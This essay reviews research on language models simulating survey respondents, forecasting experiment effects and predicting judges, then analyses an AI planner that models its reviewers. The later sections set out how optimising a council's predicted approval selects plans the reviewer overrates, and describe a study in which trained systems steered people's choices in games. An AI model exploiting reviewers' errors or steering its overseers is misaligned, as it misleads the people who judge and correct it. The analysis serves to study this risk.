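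Pew Research Center published the results in September 2026 as *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*. Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated percentages differed from the real ones by 12 points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of questions. A random sample of 11 people would miss a true share of 50% by about 12 points on average. Peng and colleagues similarly calculated that the average answer of their own twins was about as accurate as the average of ten people. Averaging thousands of twins helped so little because they shared the same errors, which don't cancel out.

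The table includes one result, on trade with China, from Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026).

| Question | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of Donald Trump's performance as president (April) | 34% | 46% |
| Say immigration officers may wear face coverings | 38% | 17% |
| Have heard a lot about data centres | 25% | 3% |
| Say China benefits more than the US from their trade | 42% | 98% |
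| Know which right the First Amendment guarantees | 52% | 98% |
| Republicans with a favourable view of Israel | 58% | 95% |
| Hispanic adults likely to follow the World Cup | 43% | 97% |

Some of these errors involve current events. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), Trump's approval fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, while the simulation gave 46% both times. The twins matched Democrats' answers closely but put Republicans' approval at 88% in April, when it had fallen to 69%. The errors were worst where circumstances had changed after the model's training data ended, but they also occurred elsewhere.

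Other errors come from stereotyping. A view that was common in a group became nearly universal among its twins, and nearly half of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose. The twins also showed more knowledge than real people and rarely chose "not sure," an answer real people gave about four times as often.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found similarly idealised answers to a standard psychological problem about vaccination. In this problem, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own, even though the disease is more dangerous. The refusal rates the paper reports for digital twins range from 0.2% to 9.4%. A planner that relied on such twins to design a vaccination campaign would expect little resistance.

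The choice of model also affects the result. Pew compared Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.1 on a subset of the questions and found that GPT-5.1 made Americans look more extreme than they are, while Opus 4.6 made them look more moderate. A council that received only one simulated poll could not tell which way the poll was wrong. It could run a second model and treat disagreement between the two as a warning, although both could make the same mistake.

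Pew's experiment used an older model than Park and colleagues' current version, set it to reason only briefly, and gave its twins no long interviews to draw on. Twins without these limits would probably do better on questions where opinion is stable. It is less clear that they would reflect a recent change in opinion unless someone also gave them recent news.

### Averages, individuals and new questions

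Group averages are easier to simulate when the true overall figure is known. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave language models the national result of a survey question and had them predict how groups such as young women or people in one region would differ from it. A model fine-tuned on published statistics from about 40 countries got the direction of these differences right 84% of the time, against 77% for a simple demographic model. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 did about as well as the fine-tuned model, and better on questions whose wording was new to the fine-tuned model. Imam's company sells a platform based on the fine-tuned model and has not released the model or its training data, so others cannot fully check the results.

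When surveys repeat questions, old answers can be enough to predict new ones. On newer surveys that mostly repeated earlier questions, the fine-tuned model was less accurate than a method that assumed each group's difference from the national figure had not changed since it was last measured. The two Claude models were slightly more accurate than both. A city that already polls residents about transport every year may therefore gain little from simulating their answers.

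Individuals are harder to predict, but how much harder depends on the subject. In the Columbia group's original survey, Ahn and colleagues compared ten questions about support for policies with 29 on other matters. People had lasting, question-specific opinions to a similar extent in both sets, but the twins captured about a quarter of the variation in these opinions on policies and less than 1% on the rest. Support for a road charge is a policy question, so a planner with good data on residents might do better than the overall correlation of 0.2 suggests, though it would still be wrong about many of them.

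Combining twins with a real survey is safer than replacing the survey. Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, which uses a sample of real people to correct a larger set of simulated answers. Suppose twins of every resident show 46% support for a charge. The city surveys 500 residents and finds 36% support, while the twins of those 500 show 47%. The twins overstate support by 11 points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the city is 46 − 11 = 35%.

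The savings from adding twins to a survey depend on how well the twins track individuals. If the correlation between twins and people is r, even unlimited twins can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most r². At a correlation of 0.2 that is 4%, which makes a survey of 1,000 people about as precise as a survey of 1,040 without twins and would hardly repay the cost of building them. At 0.6, the same survey would be about as precise as one of 1,560 people.

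Past success is also weak evidence that twins will work on new topics. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that tests on existing data do not show whether twins would work for new concepts or future measures, and that the classic tasks may have been in the models' training data. Peng and colleagues saw signs of this. Their twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to keep whatever option is already selected, in a famous experiment, but none in a new experiment the researchers designed.

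Telling a model what has changed may not be enough to improve its predictions of people's answers. Zhang and Ma simulated answers at different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic and added the date and recent events to the prompt. The models usually recognised this information, but their predictions were hardly more accurate.

Imam's paper includes a forecast for a case similar to the road charge. A city plans to close part of its metro for several months and replace it with buses. A conventional estimate, which assumes that travel falls by a fixed percentage for each 1% increase in journey time, implies that 9.3% of the affected riders will change their behaviour. When the fine-tuned model started from that estimate, it predicted 11.8%, with a stronger reaction among people under 40. Without the estimate, it predicted 45%, with little difference between short and long delays. The closure has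 not yet taken place, so nobody can say which forecast is best.

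## Predicting how people respond to something new

The forecasts for the metro closure were about how far riders would change their habits once the trains stopped. Most of a planner's forecasts are likewise about how people will respond to a change. A road charge changes every driver's situation, so a council needs to predict its effects, and an accurate picture of what residents think today is only a starting point. Researchers test this kind of prediction by having language models and people forecast the results of experiments.

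### Treatment effects

A treatment effect is the average change that a message or policy causes, compared with a control group. Suppose a city wants to know whether support for its road charge rises when people learn that the revenue will pay for buses. It splits a sample of residents at random, tells one half about the buses, and asks everyone to rate the charge from 0 to 100. If the average rating is 44 in the informed half and 40 in the other, the estimated treatment effect is 4 points. The random split should make the two halves similar in other respects.

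A researcher can estimate the same effect by having each simulated resident rate the charge in two separate sessions, one without the sentence about buses and one with it. She then subtracts the first average rating from the second. Unlike a real resident, a simulated one can answer both as someone who has heard the news and as someone who hasn't.

The table shows invented results from two such simulations.

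| | No message | Message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 40 | 44 | +4 |
| Simulation A | 55 | 59 | +4 |
| Simulation B | 41 | 42 | +1 |

Simulation A overstates support by 15 points in both conditions, so the errors cancel and its estimate of the effect is exactly right. Simulation B is never more than 2 points off, but it misses three quarters of the effect. So a model that imitates a poll poorly may still forecast effects well, and the reverse is also possible.

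To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers usually divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. If residents' ratings have an SD of 25 points, an effect of 4 points is 0.16 SD.

### Seventy survey experiments

In July 2026, *Nature* published a large test of this method by Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to drop disappointing results. The team had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans would under each condition, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones.

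GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the measured effects. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed the data in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* and reported a correlation of 0.81 across the 156 effects for which the original researchers had stated hypotheses. Memorisation doesn't explain the result, because correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended.

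GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people who had predicted the same results. The economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary that combining human and model forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. This suggests that people and GPT-4 made partly different mistakes. He also notes that the model was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples than for others, and that it estimated effects at around twice their real size.

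Correlations were lower in a second collection, which covered 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many interventions on the same population and the same outcome, so a forecaster has to distinguish between interventions with similar purposes. GPT-4 was again about as accurate as pooled forecasts, this time from experts.

### How well people forecast experiments

A pool of human forecasters is harder to match than a single forecaster. In a 2018 study, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked academic experts to forecast how hard people would work at a tedious typing task under 15 different incentives. The average of the experts' forecasts was closer to the results than 96% of the individual forecasts. If pooling helps as much elsewhere, a model that equals the pool would beat nearly every individual in it. A council that relies on one adviser's judgement could then face a large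 foresight gap, which it might almost eliminate by averaging many independent forecasts.

Choosing an adviser who specialises in the relevant field may not help. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied the 53,298 forecasts made for all 100 projects posted on a public forecasting platform between 2020 and 2024. They had results for 66 of the projects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field made no difference. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

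The average human forecast in that study predicted the results quite well but overestimated the effects, as GPT-4 did. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that specialists also overestimated how well behavioural interventions work and never consistently outperformed simple rules of thumb. People who design or study such measures for a living may have particular reason to believe in them.

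The results of some experiments are hard for almost anyone to predict. In a megastudy published in 2021, Katherine Milkman and her colleagues tested 54 four-week programmes for encouraging exercise on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Independent judges failed to predict which programmes would work best. When neither people nor models can predict which option will work best, the planner has little foresight to withhold, and the council would learn more from a trial than from consulting either.

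GPT-4 did better on an easier problem. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked it to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The small difference between GPT-4 and the experts means little in a single experiment, but the gap between the two models is large.

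### Ranking options and sizing effects

Suppose three messages raise support for a road charge by 1, 2 and 4 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8. The model ranks the messages correctly, and its predictions have a correlation of 1 with the results. Yet its errors are 1, 2 and 4 points, as large as if it had predicted that no message would have any effect. A council could rely on this model to choose the best of the three messages, but if it needed a gain of at least 6 points to win a referendum, it would wrongly expect the third message to be enough.

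Shao and colleagues found a similar result in the *Nature* data. They counted a prediction as a match if the 90% confidence interval for its error lay entirely within 0.20 SD of zero. GPT-4 passed this test on 58 of the 156 effects. Predicting no effect every time would have passed on 72, because many of the real effects were small. But GPT-4 passed on 16 effects where a prediction of zero failed, while a simulation that ignored the messages would be expected to do so on fewer than two. This suggests that GPT-4's predictions contained real information, although they were on the wrong scale.

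This kind of error is easy to correct if records exist. Before correction, GPT-4's mean squared error was only 10% lower than that of always predicting zero. Shao and colleagues then multiplied its predictions by a common factor, estimated for each study from all the other studies, and the improvement over that baseline rose to 66%. A planner that keeps a record of its past forecasts, or a reviewer with access to that record, can make the same correction.

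The factor has to suit both the model and the subject, however. Shao and colleagues also simulated an experiment in which Americans learned that 79% of their compatriots think people should try to fight global warming. The message changed real participants' beliefs about what other people think by 0.351 SD. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model released in September 2026, predicted a change of 0.065 SD, less than a fifth of the real one. Halving that prediction, as one might for GPT-4, would have made it worse. Sonnet did correctly predict that the more people had underestimated their compatriots' concern, the more the message would affect them. It was also right that people's intentions to speak up about the climate would hardly change, but a forecaster who always predicts zero would have been right about that too.

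A ranking can be dangerous even without estimates of effect size. Ashokkumar and her colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley warns that a model may refuse to write such posts but still help someone pick the most harmful ones from an existing set.

### Training models on past experiments

GPT-4 had no special training for this task. Marcel Binz and his colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Centaur, on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments (*Nature*, 2025). In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than established psychological models did.

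Critics have questioned whether Centaur simulates people at all. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues gave it a test of short-term memory in which people typically recall about seven digits, and it recalled as many as 256. This objection matters more for theories of the mind than for planning, because a model can predict people's choices without sharing their limits. A bigger problem for a planner is that Centaur is usually given a participant's earlier choices in the same task before it predicts the next one, so it can continue a pattern. There is no such pattern to continue when a city introduces its first road charge.

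Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies outside the training data, one model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% better than they had before this training, and 15% better than GPT-4o's. (Another version of the paper gives 26% and 13%.) When the training data included some conditions of a study, predictions for its other conditions improved by 71%. A city that has tried two prices for its road charge might therefore get a better forecast of the response to a third. But these figures measure how well the model matches answers within each condition, and Simulation B shows that a model can do this well and still estimate the effect poorly.

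### Realistic answers and real behaviour

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small language models predict each person's responses in a climate experiment from a profile. The researchers who ran the experiment had assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 climate messages and exercises or to a control group. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, meaning how much tedious work participants did to have trees planted.

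The models' answers looked realistic. They missed people's actual scores by 24 to 26 percentage points on average, only slightly more than two ordinary regression methods did (23 to 24 points). But they missed treatment effects by roughly 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions. The regressions had an advantage because they were fitted to participants' data. The experiment also had only about 80 people per condition in each country, so the estimates of the real effects were uncertain, and even a perfect forecaster would have seemed to make errors.

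Neither point explains why more realistic answers didn't lead to better forecasts. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10. Li and Ji also showed the models real answers from six similar people, which made the simulated answers more accurate but made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For one model, the error on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A city that chose its simulation by checking it against last year's opinion poll could easily choose one that forecasts poorly.

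Action was the hardest outcome to predict. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with planting trees (0.11). In GPT-4o-mini's simulations the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when Li and Ji had the model reason from a person's values to their behaviour. The simulations seemed to overstate how closely people's actions follow their convictions. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue against climate concern, the predicted effects on belief and policy support fell as expected, but the predicted effects on action changed erratically. The models were small and are now old, so newer ones may do better. Expecting action to follow belief is the error a council should most fear with a road charge, because residents who come to approve of cleaner air may go on driving.

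Predictions about behaviour look more accurate when they only have to get the direction right. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested predictions about 276 field experiments, which take place in everyday settings such as schools and labour markets. For each of 1,261 published conclusions, they showed a model the experiment's design and three options: the true conclusion, its opposite, and a third statement, usually that there was no relationship. GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

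GPT-4o was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%, so asking it again would rarely expose an error. Chen and colleagues found no drop in accuracy on papers from 2024, after the model's training data ended, but economists often circulate drafts years before publication, so some of the results may have been in that data. The researchers also removed numbers from the conclusions, so their test doesn't show whether the model can predict the size of an effect, such as whether a charge would reduce traffic by 2% or 20%.

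Plans often depend on finer distinctions, such as whether a measure affects poor and rich drivers differently. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one thing depends on another. *The AI interviewer* reports that an attempt to repeat 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

A simulation can also get a choice right while misjudging how people weigh price. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 language models choose between standard and premium versions of products. Like people, every model chose the premium version more often when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade instead of a routine errand. Under the theory of human choice that the study tested, such a prompt should also make buyers care less about price and more about quality, but only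 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both changes. The models were making their own choices, not forecasting anyone else's. Even so, a planner that used them as simulated drivers could correctly predict that a friendlier name makes a road charge more acceptable and still choose the wrong price.

In at least one study, people and models had similar difficulty predicting behaviour. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (Albers, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) used data from four studies of apps for quitting smoking or improving mental well-being. Five openly available models and a group of human raters predicted how a user in a given state would respond to an action by the app, such as how much effort a smoker would report after receiving personal feedback. They also predicted how the user's motivation or confidence would change, which affects how the user responds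 next time. The models' predictions were about as useful as the human ones, and both were much less useful than what the researchers could learn from real users' data.

### A test with the models of late 2026

Most of these studies used models that are years old. Vivalt (2026), *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested much newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, on experiments whose results appeared after the models' training data ended. She gave each model the researchers' registered plan, but no internet access, and asked it to forecast the effects directly rather than simulate participants. The topics ranged from online shopping to bans on phones in schools.

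The table compares forecasts of 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. The errors are in squared standard deviations, averaged so that each paper counts equally.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect, every time | 0.0400 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

Astra's error was 47% lower than the error from always predicting zero. Part of the remaining error came from chance variation in the experiments, which no forecaster could have predicted. Half of Astra's forecasts were within about 0.05 SD of the reported result. Astra was hardly better than Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, so greater general ability brought only a small gain here.

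Astra also overestimated the size of effects much less than GPT-4 had. A line fitted to the actual results against its forecasts had a slope of 0.86. A slope of 1 would mean that the forecast sizes were right on average, and about 0.5 would mean that they were twice as large as the actual ones. The comparison with GPT-4 is rough because the experiments and the method differed.

The models' uncertainty estimates gave some indication of when their predictions were likely to be wrong. Vivalt asked each model for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, they contained it 75% to 83% of the time. Errors also tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. By contrast, the more confident human forecasters in her study with DellaVigna did worse. A planner that reports its ranges along with its best guesses would help a council see which predictions are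 less reliable, which a confident adviser may not do.

These experiments may have been easier to forecast than most. Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer. Her models drafted 14,103 questions from the plans, but only about a tenth had a clear enough counterpart in the results to enter the main analysis. She also compared the models with simple rules, not with people forecasting the same effects. The study is good evidence that recent models can predict the effects of new measures, but it doesn't show how much better they do this than a reviewer.

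Newer models don't always predict people better. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people make choices while chatting with a chatbot, some after a mentally tiring conversation. They asked models to predict each person's choice from the conversation and some demographic facts. GPT-4 and closely related models predicted people's choices better than GPT-5 did, and better reproduced their tendency to stick with an existing option.

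### When people respond to one another

Most experiments treat people separately, so that one participant's response doesn't affect another's. A road charge is different, because every driver who stays at home leaves more room for the rest. Suppose a city tests its charge on a few hundred volunteers, and 25% of them stop driving into the centre. The roads are as full as ever, since nobody else is paying. Once the charge applies to everyone, traffic falls and the faster journeys tempt some drivers back. Let p be the share of the original drivers who still drive, and suppose that

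p = 0.75 + 0.25(1 − p)

The second term represents the drivers who return because the roads are emptier. Solving for p gives 0.8, so the charge cuts traffic by 20%. A planner could forecast the experiment perfectly and still overestimate the plan's effect by a quarter.

A transport model can include this feedback as an equation. Simulating people one at a time leaves it out, so researchers have to let the simulated people interact, which introduces new errors. Shao and colleagues recreated an experiment in which groups of five discussed a problem after each member had received different facts. An AI facilitator brought 2.9 more of the 30 facts into the discussion in human groups, but only 1.0 more when Sonnet 5.5 played all five members, and 1.8 fewer when another model, Mistral, did.

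Sonnet could not have matched the human result, because its groups already shared an average of 27.2 facts without a facilitator, which left room for at most 2.8 more. The simulated members told each other nearly everything they knew, whereas people often don't, which is why a facilitator helps them. A planner that tested a public consultation on such groups would probably conclude that the city hardly needed one, because the simulated residents would already have heard each other's objections.

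## When the person predicted is the reviewer

The council has to approve a road charge before any driver can react to it. Predicted approval is the planner's estimate of how favourably a reviewer will judge a plan. Councillors' approval may be easier to predict than the response of drivers who have never faced a charge, because councillors have voted on many earlier proposals and often explained their votes in public. Judges leave even fuller records, and researchers have long tried to forecast their decisions.

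### Forecasting judges' votes

Justices of the US Supreme Court mostly decide whether to affirm or reverse a lower court's ruling. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, forecast more than 240,000 of their votes in about 28,000 cases between 1816 and 2015. Their model was a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random samples of the data and averages their predictions. To predict each term, they trained it only on earlier terms. Its inputs were coded facts such as the subject of the dispute, the court the case came from, and how often each justice had voted to reverse or had dissented. They did not include the legal arguments.

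The model correctly predicted 71.9% of votes and 70.2% of case outcomes. Guessing the most common outcome of the previous ten terms would have correctly predicted 66.2% of votes and 67.5% of case outcomes. The researchers chose the ten-term window in hindsight because it worked well, which gave this simple rule a small unfair advantage. Even so, knowing the justices' records added only a few percentage points. Compared with simple rules, the model also did worse under Chief Justice John Roberts than it had for over a century.

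Colleagues' votes are more informative. *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2011) predicted one justice's vote from the other eight votes in the same case and the Court's voting record, without using information about the law or the dispute. The method predicted 83% of votes correctly, according to *DRAssist* (2025). It can't forecast a whole case in advance, since it needs eight of the nine votes. But a planner that already knows how most of a committee will vote could use a similar method to predict the last undecided member.

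Newer models can read the documents. For *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model on fifteen years of Supreme Court decisions, filings and oral arguments, then tested it on the term that began in October 2024. The table compares its results with those of a crowd of human forecasters for the same term. The first two rows cover a different period, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

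| Forecaster | Period | Votes | Case outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest recent outcome | 1816–2015 | 66.2% | 67.5% |
| Katz and colleagues' model | 1816–2015 | 71.9% | 70.2% |
| Human crowd | 2024–25 term | 80% | 76% |
| Stiglitz's model | 2024–25 term | 74% | 82% |

The model was worse than the crowd at predicting votes but better at predicting outcomes. A forecast can get two justices wrong in a 7–2 decision and still get the outcome right. Stiglitz advises some caution about the model's lead on outcomes, since a single term has few cases and six percentage points amounts to a handful of them. Human crowds had consistently beaten algorithms before, so these results don't show that either is much better at predicting.

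Stiglitz also trained a version of the model without the oral arguments, in which justices question the lawyers. Its forecasts were notably worse. They were much worse for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor but only very slightly worse for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. Some reviewers' questions are therefore strong evidence of how they will vote, and a planner might learn from recordings of council hearings in the same way.

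Language models without special training rely heavily on politics to predict people. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the following term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but much of their accuracy about individual justices came from relying on the Court's usual ideological alignment. They predicted ideological splits too often, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. Pew Research Center's digital twins stereotyped Republicans and Democrats in a similar way.

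Judging a case is a different task from predicting how a court will judge it. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), three models from 2024 judged which party should win in real cases that had divided the judges. They agreed with the court between 46% and 54% of the time, which is about chance, and agreed with one another more often than with the court. Similarly, a planner that submits the plan it considers best may be poor at predicting what the council will accept, unless it has learned about the council separately.

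### France's ban on profiling judges

In 2019 France restricted this kind of research. Article 33 of that year's justice reform forbids reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their work. Members of the governing party in the lower house of parliament tabled an amendment with nearly the same wording. An official inquiry had preceded the reform, and one of the witnesses it cited later described its concerns in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*. According to that account, the inquiry feared that statistics on each judge would help litigants shop for a favourable court and help campaigners target individuals. It also feared that people would trust the courts less if they thought verdicts depended on who the judge was.

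Research that complies with the ban suggests that it sometimes does. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) studied 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separated, with the judges' names replaced by pseudonyms. French law gives judges unusual freedom in these cases because it lists factors to consider without ranking them. A language model extracted the facts from each ruling, and other programs predicted whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both. Zambrano trained some of these programs on one judge's rulings each, and another on the rulings of many judges together.

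The single-judge programs consistently did better, although the general one had 20 to 100 times as much data. On the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases, the best single-judge programs reached 92.85% and the general one 82.63%. The top score among so many programs is probably partly luck. The facts also came from the rulings, and a judge who has decided in favour of the mother may describe the family in a way that supports that decision. A forecast made before the hearing couldn't draw on that description, so these figures probably overstate how well anyone could predict the judges in advance.

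The ban has stayed narrow. The Ecologist and Social group in the Assemblée nationale later proposed an amendment to protect lawyers' identities as well. Neither the ban nor the amendment covers councillors, so a planner could profile each member of a French city council without breaking this particular rule.

### How a model of a judge can beat the judge

A statistical model of someone's judgements can be more accurate than the person it imitates. In a 1970 paper, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg demonstrated this with clinicians who diagnosed patients from their scores on a personality test. He fitted a formula to each clinician's diagnoses, without using the correct ones. On average, the formulas diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians did.

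The main reason is that people are inconsistent. A councillor might give a proposal 60 points on Monday and 70 on Friday, while a formula that copies her usual weighting of cost, fairness and convenience gives it the same score each time. Suppose the formula's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with how well plans turn out and explain 64% of the variation in her scores, with the other 36% coming from her mood and other chance influences. Her own scores then have a correlation of only 0.5 × √0.64 = 0.4 with how well plans turn out, lower than the formula's because they include those chance influences.

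Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, lists reduced noise as one of five ways an imitator can outdo the people it learned from. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, 123 retired judges and several language models sentenced offenders in two fictional cases. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did, though consistent sentences can still be wrong or unjust.

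The advantage disappears when a person knows something that the formula's inputs leave out. If a councillor marks down a plan because she has heard that the railway station will close, a formula would treat her lower score as random error and lose the information. Removing a councillor's inconsistency may let a formula choose better plans than she does, but it also prevents the formula from predicting her inconsistent verdicts.

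### Reward models

AI companies already train models to predict human approval. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score, so that a larger lead in score means a higher probability of being chosen. The usual formula is

Probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A leads by one point, the model expects people to prefer it 73% of the time. During training, a program adjusts the model until the choices that people really made become as probable as possible. Developers then train a language model to write answers to which the reward model gives high scores.

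A reward model can predict human raters' choices almost as accurately as the raters' disagreement with one another allows. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) described one such model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. One rater's choice matched another's about 73% of the time. The reward model's predictions matched raters' choices almost as often, 72% of the time for raters who had supplied its training data and 70% for other raters.

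General language models can also do this. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. GPT-4 didn't need information about individual experts to do this, because a model that always predicts the more popular answer can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, just as it can exceed a person's retest consistency.

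Both results concern models that are now old and raters who compared chatbot answers. Unlike a council deciding on a road charge, these raters do not face voters or have to live with the result. The council's approval also depends on matters outside the draft, such as an approaching election, so a score of this kind would probably predict it less well.

Optimising for predicted approval can still produce good work. Cunningham cites a study by Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model to write summaries that people would rate highly. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He suggests that people can often recognise a good answer they could not have written, and that a model of their judgements lets a computer search for such answers. He adds that the human writers may not have been aiming at the standards the raters used, so the comparison may be unfair.

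### The best of a thousand plans

A search for approval also finds plans that the reviewer overrates. Suppose that V is a plan's true value to the city and E is the reviewer's error, so that her approval is

A = V + E

V and E are independent, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reviewer is unbiased, because she overrates plans as often as she underrates them. The variances of independent quantities add, so her approval has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, about 1.41.

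Now the planner drafts 1,000 plans and submits the one she would approve of most. The highest of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the submitted plan's approval is 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6 points. Real value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of this, or about 2.3 points.

| Number of plans | Approval of the winner | True value | Error |
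|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The reviewer gains a lot from the search, because a plan chosen at random would be worth 0 on average. But she believes the winning plan is twice as good as it is. If a road charge has to be worth at least 3 points to justify its cost, she will usually approve a plan she should reject.

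This can happen without anyone deceiving her. A thousand honest plans contain some that she happens to overrate, and those are more likely to rank first. A human consultant would get the same result by showing her a thousand drafts and keeping her favourite. But an AI planner can easily write a thousand drafts and, if it predicts her approval well, needs to show her only one. Drexler's open agency model, in which people choose among many plans and discard most of them, has the same problem if all the evaluations share the same errors.

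In practice, a planner can only estimate her approval. Suppose its estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with her real judgements and reflect value and error equally well. If it submits the plan with the highest estimate out of 1,000, her approval is 2.3 on average, with about 1.1 points each from value and error. If the correlation is 0.9, her approval averages 4.1, with about 2.1 points from each. A better model of the reviewer therefore leads the planner to submit a plan that is both more valuable and more overrated.

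The result changes if the planner could already judge plans better than she can. A planner that knew every plan's true value and ignored her errors would choose one worth 3.2 points. If it then learned to predict her errors and switched to maximising her approval, the value of its choice to the city would fall to 2.3, while her approval would rise from 3.2 to 4.6.

The split between value and error depends on how much each varies. If the reviewer's errors had a standard deviation of 2, the winning plan would have an approval of 7.2, of which only 1.4 would be value. Errors may well vary more for a road charge than for a bridge, since the council has to guess how drivers will behave. The bell curves are also a simplification, as is the independence of V and E. Value and error can be related, for example if ambitious plans are both better and easier to overrate.

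### Steering people in laboratory games

So far, the reviewer's judgements have stayed fixed while the planner searched for a plan that suited them. A system might also influence what people do by controlling what they experience. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested this in three simple games.

They first recorded people playing each game normally and trained a neural network to predict each player's next choice. They then trained a second system against this simulated player, because training it on real people would have taken far too long. The second system was rewarded whenever the simulated player did what the researchers wanted. They then tested it against new participants recruited online.

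In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes earned a cent. The system decided when each square would pay, but it had to make exactly 25 payments available on each over the whole game. It tried to make players prefer one particular square. In the second game, players had to press a key whenever a common symbol appeared and do nothing when a rare one did. The system could change only the order of the symbols, and it received no information about the player.

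The third was a ten-round trust game. In each round the player received 20 units and could invest any number of them with the system. The researchers tripled the investment, and the system decided how much to pay back. They trained one version to earn as much as possible for itself and another to make the final earnings equal.

| Game and goal | New participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two squares: make players prefer one of them | 157 | Players chose it 70% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split |
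| Key presses: cause mistakes | 139 | 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust game: earn the most | 209 | Earned more than random repayments did |
| Trust game: equalise earnings | 155 | Left a smaller gap than random repayments did |

The system worked better when it was trained on an accurate model of people. The researchers also trained a version against a standard learning algorithm, and it got the simulated human player to make the desired choice only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the system trained on human data. Against real people, the system trained on human data managed 70%. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the rate may have dropped because the two groups of participants differed. They also warn that a model based on normal play can be wrong about situations that normal play never produces. A planner that tries to influence a council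 in unfamiliar ways would have the same problem.

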